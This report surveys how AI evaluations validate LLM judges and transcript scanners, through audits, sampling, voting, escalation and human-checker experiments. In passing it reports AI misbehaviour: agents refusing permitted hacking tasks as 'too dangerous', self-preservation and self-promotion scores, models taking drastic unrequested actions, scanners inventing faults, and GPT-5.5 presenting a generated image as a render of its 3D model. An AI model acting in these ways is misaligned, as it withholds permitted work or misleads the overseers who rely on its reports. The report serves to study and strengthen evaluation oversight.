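### A shared procedure for transcript scanners

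CAISI later contributed these lessons to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other testing organisations, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The joint paper, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts, including an LLM judge.

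Dubois and colleagues warn that LLM scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript, and so invent a fault when that content would count against the agent. The researchers recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, with line numbers where possible, which they say reduces false reports and helps people check the remaining ones. Scanners also sometimes refuse to analyse a transcript, or start doing the agent's task instead of judging it.

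To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts and compare their labels with its output. Dubois and colleagues advise that the labellers not see the scanner's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect. The joint testing exercise seems to have followed a less strict rule. If the scanner reports only positive cases, the set must also include transcripts it did not flag. A team that changes the model behind its scanner has to validate the whole scanner again.

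Their worked example shows why people should read some transcripts before building anything. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found the agents had often refused to continue because a step seemed "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so they wrote instructions for an LLM scanner to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

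The scanner's category matched the human label on 99% of 400 samples. The judges in the joint exercise did much worse, but refusals are relatively easy to recognise. The researchers labelled the samples themselves, used the results to refine one of the category definitions, and then ran the scanner on the same samples again. The result of the second run is weaker evidence, because a definition adjusted to fit a set of examples will tend to do well on them.

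*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a safer way to develop and check scanners that detect flaws in the tests rather than in the agents. The researchers developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, some with human grades and some with planted violations. They then froze the scanners and compared their output with human judgments on a separate set.

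There is no agreed size for a validation set, and Dubois and colleagues list this as a question that still needs research. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical method that estimates a judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question.

### Forty transcripts behind Bloom's judge

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios and plays the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

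In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) refined the judge's instructions by reading transcripts and looking for mistakes. They then labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Anthropic's summary lists 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

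With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1, while the interval for GPT-OSS-120B runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. This is enough to show that Opus 4.1 ranked these transcripts much as the researchers did and that GPT-OSS-120B did not. The overall figure is weak evidence about any single behaviour, because the transcripts covered 12 behaviours with only three or four transcripts each. The judge could be nearly useless at recognising one of them without much effect on that figure.

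The comparison also favours the Claude models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the instructions on the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, so another model might have done better with instructions written for it. The low scores are a reason not to use another model as the judge in Bloom without further work, but they don't show that GPT-5 is a poor judge in general.

A rank correlation does not measure whether a judge puts the right share of transcripts above the cut-off of 7, so Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two extremes. The researchers then read the few transcripts that the model had rated low and people high, or the reverse. Some were full of technical jargon and others showed borderline behaviour. They found no systematic error, though with so few cases only a very strong pattern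 would have been visible.

In a second test, which did not depend on human scores, the researchers instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user or promoting themselves, and checked whether Bloom scored these models higher than unaltered ones. It did so for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the researchers would have counted as a failure of the judge if they had not read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often.

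### Reading the transcripts behind a score

Petri, another Anthropic tool, looks for unexpected behaviours instead of measuring a known one. An "auditor" model holds long conversations with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcripts on qualities such as deception. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so errors by its judge can affect how the company describes the safety of its own products.

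When Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025, it explained that the judge scores transcripts and passes the most concerning ones to researchers, and it advised users to combine the scores with careful reading. Readers are more likely to catch the judge's false alarms than the faults it misses, since they may never see a transcript with a reassuring score.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 now score each transcript independently, which gives 1,086 scores for the 362 transcripts of each tested model. Bloom's published results had relied on a single Claude judge, and the Claude models came out best overall. That judge gave Opus 4.1 one of the highest rates of self-preservation, so it was not simply favouring its own family. Using judges from three developers still makes favouritism less of a worry, but it does not remove the errors that models from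 different companies share.

The same release shows why researchers need to read transcripts as well as scores. After Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower for taking drastic action without being asked. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably not noticed the opportunities to misbehave, which now appeared later and among mundane material. The judge may have scored every transcript correctly, but it would have been a mistake to interpret the lower scores as evidence of safer models.

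### Work graded by hand

Some organisations have people grade an AI model's work directly and compare the result with an automatic score. An early example is the 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now far out of date. The automatic grader was a set of tests written by the projects' developers, and the agent's code passed them 38% of the time.

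METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, asking whether a project could accept each one without substantial further work. None met that standard. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, though the tests had missed a fault in the main function of one. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one of the four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do one of the tasks from scratch.

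Four submissions are too few to estimate how often code that passed the tests was unusable. Even if half of such code were acceptable, all four submissions would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The projects also had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. But the kinds of fault are informative because tests of a program's output were never designed to detect them. A developer who validated an LLM judge against such tests would not learn whether the judge detected these faults.

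More recent tests still use human graders for complex work. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, well enough for a client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an LLM judge that the index's makers built to save money. The judge inspects the agent's work and a professional's in the usual software, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The makers calibrated it on earlier models but concluded that human judges remain necessary.

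In one submission, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator rather than from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge that saw only the picture would have accepted it as a real picture of the model.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Even a perfect judge gives a misleading result if the test is faulty. In the joint exercise, one hacking puzzle told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

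*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool built to find such faults. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 reads a task's instructions, required files and grading method, then reports any problems and cites the files that show them. The agent rates a problem as major if it makes the task unsolvable and minor if an expert could work around it.

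The team ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%). About half of the problems reported in safety benchmarks concerned grading. Wang and colleagues name unreliable LLM judges as one of the causes.

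An LLM judge produced these reports, so they may include false alarms. Wang and colleagues gave the most weight to comparisons with faults others had found independently, and less to prepared lists of known faults and an internal study with human raters. The table compares the tool's reports with one set of repairs and two prepared lists, counting only close matches.

| Benchmark | Source of the known faults | Known faults found | Reports that matched a known fault |
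|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Repairs by the benchmark's maintainers | 14 of 21 | 58% |
| BixBench | A list made for testing auditors | 15 of 24 | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench | A list made for testing auditors | 10 of 12 | 41% |

A report that matched nothing on the list could still be correct, because the maintainers had not repaired every fault. The researchers therefore examined seven other Terminal-Bench tasks in which the tool had reported major problems. Eight of its 11 reports on those tasks were correct and a ninth was partly correct. This suggests that the tool's true precision is higher than 58%, but 11 reports are too few to say by how much.

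Applying these figures to the headline result gives a rough estimate of how many tasks are faulty. If the Terminal-Bench rates held for all tasks, about 15% of tasks would be both flagged and faulty. The tool would have found only two-thirds of the faulty tasks, so the true share of faulty tasks would be between 22% and 23%. At the ScienceAgentBench rates, it would be about 13%. Faults missing from the lists would raise both estimates.

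Both sets of rates may not apply to the whole audit. These comparisons used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and on Terminal-Bench the tool could read transcripts of agents attempting the tasks, which it could not do in the main audit. All three benchmarks involve running code, so they are a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on medical questions or safety tests, where it reported the most problems.

Wang and colleagues also removed the flagged tasks from two benchmarks and recalculated the scores. The average rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings. Scores would rise if the removed tasks were unsolvable, but also if they were merely difficult. A benchmark's maintainers would therefore need to confirm each reported fault before deleting the task, or they could make the test easier by mistake.

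## Manual audits and other safeguards: designs and tests

A manual audit measures how often a judge is wrong on the work it is currently grading. Many studies do this casually. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises researchers for comparing judges with experts on convenience samples (items that were easy to obtain) without justifying the sample size.

### The steps of an audit

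A sound audit has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error, with rulings on borderline cases.
2. Draw a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including acceptances.
3. Have people label the sampled work without seeing the verdicts.
4. Have a second person label part of the sample independently.
5. Report TPR and TNR, each with a 95% interval.
6. Repeat the audit when the judge, its prompt or the graded models change.

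Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether coding models refused impossible requests, such as requests to use a software package that does not exist. Under their written rules, a reply that calls the task impossible but then supplies the code counts as a hallucination. Without this rule, two careful people could label such a reply differently.

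The researchers labelled 138 replies before seeing the judge's verdicts. The final labels matched 94% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91. The judge flagged 42 of the 45 hallucinations, or 93%, but with so few cases the 95% interval is about 82% to 98%.

Before settling the final labels, Dasu and colleagues re-examined every case where their first label differed from the judge's verdict, but not the cases where the two matched. This procedure can only raise agreement, and it leaves mistakes that the person and the judge share undetected. Re-examining some of the matching cases as well would have been fairer.

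Having a second person label the same items shows how much people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled labels often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, three people labelled 997 replies. Agreement among the people, and between people and judges, was lowest on prompts that disguised their purpose, which suggests that replies to those prompts were hard for both people and judges to classify.

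### How many acceptances to check

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the judge accepts 944, and 56 of these (about 6%) are invalid. The chance that n randomly chosen acceptances include no invalid output is 0.94ⁿ. An auditor who checks 20 has a 29% chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who checks 60 has a chance of about 2.4%.

The same calculation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. If a share p of the acceptances is invalid, a random sample of n will contain no invalid ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n random checks find no faults, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

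| Acceptances checked | Chance of finding no fault if 6% are invalid | Upper limit if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 15% |
| 60 | 2.4% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1% |

A judge can make few errors among the outputs it accepts and still have a low true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid outputs it rejects. If a manual check of 60 of its 944 accepted outputs found no errors, about 47 of the 944 could still be invalid. If the judge had correctly rejected only 19 outputs, its TNR could be as low as 29%.

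### Why checking only rejections misleads

Developers often audit the rejections first, because wrongly rejected outputs tend to draw complaints. In the example, an auditor who read all 56 rejections would find 37 of them wrong and conclude that the judge was too strict. The obvious remedy would be to make the judge more lenient, even though it already accepts 56 of the 75 invalid outputs.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a production system that turns questions about a table of telecom customers into database queries. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each query answered its question faithfully, but analysts kept finding sound queries that it had rejected. Two of the researchers then labelled 234 queries, drawn mainly from the rejected ones, and found that the kappa between their labels and the judge's was 0.04.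 On a random sample of 200 queries, the kappa was 0.42. The judge looked no better than chance on the first set because that set contained so many of its mistakes.

That set still helped find the cause. About two-thirds of its 148 false alarms came from one error. The judge assumed that the codes in one column ran from A to D, although the valid codes also include E and z. It therefore objected to queries for including "invalid grades", which the questions had never asked to exclude.

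The researchers tried four new prompts on the same 234 queries:

| Prompt | Valid queries rejected | Faulty queries accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Explicit rubric | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| No preview of the query's results | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Strict | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |

Each new prompt removed most of the false alarms but made the judge miss far more faults. The set exaggerates both changes, because it consists mainly of queries that the original prompt had rejected, rightly or wrongly. But a judge that accepts 60% of faulty queries is a poor validator, and someone who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed the missed faults.

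Replacing the judge worked much better. On the random sample, the open model Qwen3.6 27B had a kappa of 0.94 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.93. Qwen cost about 1/300 as much per call.

### Sampling both groups

Reading every rejection is efficient if the auditor also samples the acceptances and weights each group by its size. In the example of 1,000 outputs, suppose the auditor labels all 56 rejections and 200 of the 944 acceptances, and finds 12 invalid outputs among the 200. Each sampled acceptance represents 4.72 outputs, so the 12 represent about 57 invalid acceptances. With 19 correct rejections, the estimated TNR is 19/(19 + 57), or 25%.

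The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 37%. If the auditor spread the same 256 labels at random over all the outputs, the interval would run from about 11% to 47%. The weighting is essential because without it the auditor would count 19 rejections among 31 invalid outputs and report a TNR of 61%.

An auditor can also group outputs by the graded model's stated confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 labels divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, while a simple random sample would be off by about 2.8. Taking the same number from each group raised the typical error to 4.6 points because it used too many labels on small groups.

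The method does not require the model's confidence to be accurate, because random sampling within each group keeps the estimate right on average. The confidence figures help only if they separate better answers from worse ones.

An audit can also run continuously. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method in which people label a randomly chosen 5–15% of items and the auditor can stop at any point. The method's intervals remained valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of items. Choosing the audited items randomly made the intervals valid, and better judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

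### A three-tier grader

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, built a grader that strictly limits what a language model may decide. They were testing whether models with web search gave outdated answers or cited pages that contradicted them, and they had more than 30,000 replies to grade. The grader has three tiers:

1. Code decides whatever it can by matching text. It compares the answer with the expected value, for example, and requires any quotation to match the archived page exactly.
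2. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, handles some of what remains. It reads the archived page without seeing the reply and must support each finding with a quotation, which code then looks up in the page. It may only pass a reply and can never fail one.
3. People decide everything else, including unclear cases, quotations that the code could not find, and any adverse finding that needs judgement.

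The quotation rule stops the model from relying on text that does not exist, but the model can still misread a genuine passage. That is a good reason for the other restriction, which requires a person to read every citation before it counts as unfaithful.

In CAISI's search for cheating, described earlier, people also confirmed the important findings, but a transcript that no reviewer flagged passed by default. The three-tier grader passes a reply only if the code, a verified quotation or a person supports it.

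To qualify for each type of check, the language model had to agree with human labels on at least 90% of cases and have no passes that a person had contradicted. On whether a page supported a citation, it agreed on 30 of 31 cases. This is a loose test, since the 95% interval for that result is about 84% to 99%. By the rule of three, even 31 uncontradicted passes would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%.

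The later checks are stronger evidence. People graded a fixed 5% of cases without the model and blindly re-graded a random 10% of the cases it passed. In the blind re-grading, they agreed with 181 of 194 passes (93%). Walters and colleagues do not say how many of the other 13 contained an unfaithful citation. Even a few could matter, because they report unfaithful citation rates of only 1.0% to 9.4% for the tested models.

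The checks also found another 41 cases in which the model had marked sound citations about living people as unsupported. The researchers say these errors changed none of their reported rates.

The human graders were not perfectly consistent either. When they regraded 31 cases without seeing their first labels, they gave the same label to 28 (kappa 0.848). In a second check, they repeated 96 of 103 labels (kappa 0.865). The design reduced human work, but they still graded a total of 4,108 answers by hand.

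Code can also grade cases that a judge handles badly. When Dasu and colleagues used Claude as a judge, it often mislabeled empty replies as refusals, probably because its instructions included a note that the task was impossible. The researchers added a rule that labels empty replies as failures without using Claude. The rule affected 33 of 6,137 replies.

### Votes, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tested ways of combining their 14 validators to estimate the share of valid comments from each of six models. The worst single validator was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. A majority vote, which counted a comment as valid if at least eight validators did, reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points.

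Much of the remaining error came from badly formatted verdicts. A missing verdict counted against the comment, and 9.7% of verdicts were missing. Repairing labels, line numbers and near-matching text cut the share of missing verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. Developers should therefore fix the script that collects the verdicts before adding more judges.

Their best voting rule was a veto, which called a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 validators did. Its largest error was 2.8 points on the repaired data and 4.4 on the original. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

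The veto estimated the share of valid comments well but was still poor at catching invalid ones, with a TPR of 95.5% and a TNR of 30.9%. In the example with 75 invalid outputs, it would catch 23 and wrongly reject 42 valid ones. The estimate is accurate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out when about 93% of the outputs are valid.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. All 14 validators missed the same 26% or so of the invalid comments, which even a single-vote veto would let through. They unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid comments, so the same veto would reject about 42% of them. Enlarging the panel would also help little, because in Kohli's tests, judges beyond the fifth added almost no independent information.

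The third remedy was regression. The researchers applied the pass-rate formula described earlier to every pair of a graded model and a validator. With 14 models and 14 validators, this gave 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns (14 shares of valid comments, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs). They then searched for the values of the unknowns that best fitted both the pass rates and the human labels.

Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can result from either good comments or lenient validators. With human labels for five models, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

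The 1.2 is the average error over six tests, each with a different model held out, whereas the 2.8 for the veto is the largest of six errors, so the comparison exaggerates the regression's advantage. But the researchers also report that, with four or more labelled models, even the worst choice of calibration models gave a smaller error than the best vote.

The six models were also similar in quality, which made the task easier. Without any judge, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points and a largest error of 7.0. The regression clearly improved on this guess, while the majority vote on the unrepaired data did much worse.

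### Whether error rates stay stable

The regression assumes that each validator has the same TPR and TNR for every model it grades, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. They tested the method on models released within a couple of years of one another, so the results show little about how it would handle a much more capable model.

Other evidence suggests that a judge's accuracy on one model's answers may not hold for another's. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took questions for which GPT-4o had written flawed answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers to 200 of them, with the same types of error. The judges' accuracy was on average 17.8 points lower on Claude's answers, although an automated check had rated the two sets of flaws equally subtle. A developer who measured TNR on GPT-4o's answers and used it to correct Claude's score would overestimate Claude's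 performance.

Fiedler found similar instability in the biology experiment described earlier, and it persisted with a different judge. Youden's J for Gemma 4 31B was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. A developer can detect this instability only by labelling some answers from each model, which is part of the work that a shared calibration was meant to save.

### What the labels cost

Jain and colleagues spent 200 person-hours on labelling, or about an hour for every 25 comments. At that speed, a person could label 300 random comments from a new model in about 12 hours. The estimate would typically be off by about 1.2 points, the same as the regression's. The regression would therefore save labour only after about 17 new models, and only if the validators' error rates stayed the same.

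Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches more generally. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and graded model. Calibrating the judge required fewer human labels than auditing the answers directly in only six of those pairs, and in none on a harder benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have required four times as many labels as a direct audit.

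Even in the six favourable pairs, the cost of running the judge could cancel the saving. Using the judge was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than 9 cents in the best case and $21.55 in the worst. These figures apply to the inversion formula, but tuned PPI would avoid the worst losses.

### Escalation

Escalating a judge's doubtful verdicts works best when those verdicts are also the most likely to be wrong, but a judge's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to its errors. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. Judges can also misinterpret the question. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, and many gave high numbers for actions they had called safe. A rule that sent cases with high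 numbers to a doctor would have escalated many of the wrong ones.

The most detailed test of confidence-based escalation sent doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities but no text, and passed its less confident verdicts to GPT-6. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. With a threshold fixed in advance, they escalated 31% of 1,610 comparisons. The combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

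The savings depended on the task. On two new, harder sets of questions, with thresholds based on 100 human labels per set, the pair matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the comparisons and saved only a quarter of the cost.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when an incorrect answer was written more elaborately than the correct one. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong on such pairs, compared with 1.5% when the correct answer was more elaborate. On general prose with no reference text, JEV was right only 53.5% of the time but reported an average confidence of 91%. Its confidence there was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped filter out the errors.

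A stronger model may also repeat the first judge's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined JEV's most confident errors and found that other LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Escalating to those judges improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds. Escalating to another model is therefore mainly a way to save money, and a person is more likely to catch an error the models share.

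Developers can also set the threshold to reach a target level of agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) measured how often such methods reached a target of 85% agreement in repeated runs. The success rate depended on the confidence measure, and a measure learned from data did better than the alternatives.

Disagreement between judges can be used to select cases for human review without relying on the judges' stated confidence. Liu, Wu and Fang had three strong judges decide a case only when they all agreed, which left about 10% for people. Kappa was 0.79 on the cases decided automatically, compared with 0.73 when a majority decided every case. The gain came from leaving out the hard cases, not from more accurate judges.

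Adding a weak judge can sharply reduce how many queries this arrangement decides automatically. When GPT-4o-mini joined the panel, the share fell from 90% to 29%. The researchers suggest checking which judge is right when two disagree. GPT-5.4 mini was right in 142 of its 154 disagreements with GPT-4o-mini, so the weaker judge mostly added noise. Its disagreements with Qwen split 12 to 7, which suggests that those queries were difficult.

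Unanimous verdicts still need a random audit because all the judges may miss the same fault, as all 14 validators of programming feedback often did. Sending every rejection to a person is simpler, but it can create a lot of unnecessary work when faults are rare. In the clinical study, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of cases had a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

### A validation protocol, tested

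Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, a checklist of five steps to complete before deploying a judge.

| Step | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| Report Cohen's kappa with raw agreement and treat kappa as the main result | Exposes a judge that accepts almost everything, but does not show which kind of mistake a judge makes |
| Swap the order of the two answers and measure the bias towards one position | Finds a common bias in comparisons, but does not apply to a validator that sees one output at a time |
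| Repeat the test at least three times at the least random setting, without stored responses | Finds unstable verdicts, but not errors that recur every time |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness | Guards against a misleading ranking, but does not test the developer's own work |
| If consistency exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Catches judges that are consistently biased by position, but not other consistent errors |

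Kappa should not be the only main result, as the database case shows. When the researchers removed the preview, kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.37, but the share of faulty queries accepted also rose, from 14% to 60%. Kappa also varies with how the auditor chose the sample, from 0.04 to 0.42 for the same judge. Reporting TPR and TNR from a random or properly weighted sample would reveal both problems.

The benchmark step would not have helped much in choosing a judge for those queries. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 mini had similar kappas on MT-Bench (0.40 and 0.38) and JudgeBench (0.33 and 0.37), but differed on the random sample of database queries (0.42 and 0.67).

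The protocol takes little effort because public benchmarks already have labels, so it is a sensible way to eliminate weak candidates. It does not require human labels for the work the judge will grade, set a minimum for kappa, or say when to repeat the checks. A developer can watch for unannounced changes to the judge model by running it every week on the same small set of labelled outputs.

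## Experiments on people who check automated grades, and rules that require them

Audits and escalation both depend on people noticing a judge's mistakes. In experiments, people notice many of them, but they can do worse when they see the machine's verdict before reaching their own. Anchoring and automation bias can both cause this. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees, whatever its source. Automation bias is undue deference to a machine. Hiding the verdict until people have reached their own prevents both biases, but hiding only the fact that it came from a machine still allows anchoring.

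### A wrong mark from a colleague or a computer

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek schoolteachers in a preregistered experiment. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair one.

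| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Three points too generous | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the harsh case. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, the algorithm label increased the average distance by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of 1.39 (about 8% to 36%). This does not mean that 22% more teachers missed the error. Without adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Both figures estimate the same effect because the labels were assigned at random.

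In the generous case, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval included an effect as large as the one in the harsh case, so teachers may also defer to a generous algorithm.

The label mattered less than the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark and had the correct answers in front of them, they corrected only about half of a three-point error. They may have anchored on the 5, or some may not normally give exactly 8 for four correct answers out of five. Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so their experiment measures the effect of the label but not the total effect of seeing a mark first.

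Their explanation for the label's effect is less convincing than the effect itself. They attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as more competent than a harsh colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both cases. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or called themselves good with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons, because some of the groups' intervals overlap. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that teachers who are confident with technology will be better checkers.

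### Errors that checkers catch and miss

How well people check also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven were wrong.

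People judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the 43% they would have scored by accepting every figure. They caught 82% of figures with typos, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen. They also rejected correct figures 79% of the time when confirming them required the same kind of knowledge.

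In the programming feedback, too, invented faults were easier to spot than incorrect suggestions. Human checkers are therefore more likely to catch invented faults than misjudged ones, unless they know the subject.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did showing people three wrong figures at the start, which might have been expected to make them more careful. When people had to supply the right value for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. A system that makes rejecting a verdict more work than accepting it will probably get more acceptances, whether or not the verdicts are correct.

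People's attitudes mattered more. Those who had expressed more doubt about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and its results could not show whether making someone more sceptical would improve their checking. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions.

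### Judging before seeing the advice

A simple way to limit both biases is to have the checker decide before seeing the AI's judgment. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded a choice before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise it, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the twelve recommendations were misleading.

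When the recommendation was misleading, the group that decided first had 1.91 times the other group's odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. For example, if the other group had been right 50% of the time, the group that decided first would have been right about 66% of the time. It was also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation completely.

When the recommendation was sound, the group that decided first did slightly worse, with odds of a right answer 0.82 times as high. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect, because people who have committed to a wrong answer may ignore good advice. Starting again from 50%, it would lower the share of right answers to about 45%. At those rates, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in about a quarter of cases or more. The case for deciding first is therefore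 strongest where a judge is weak or where missing its errors is especially harmful.

The Greek experiment covered choices about teaching, not marks. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered plan for an experiment scheduled for autumn 2025, would assign teachers to mark short pieces of student work with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a brief explanation. Comparing the first two conditions would measure how far a suggestion moves a teacher's mark, which the Greek experiment could not do.

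### When people and AI do better together

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence that people can improve on an LLM judge. In the study, an AI system and paid online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. The AI searched the web for evidence and was right 87.7% of the time. Individual workers, who could also search, were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time.

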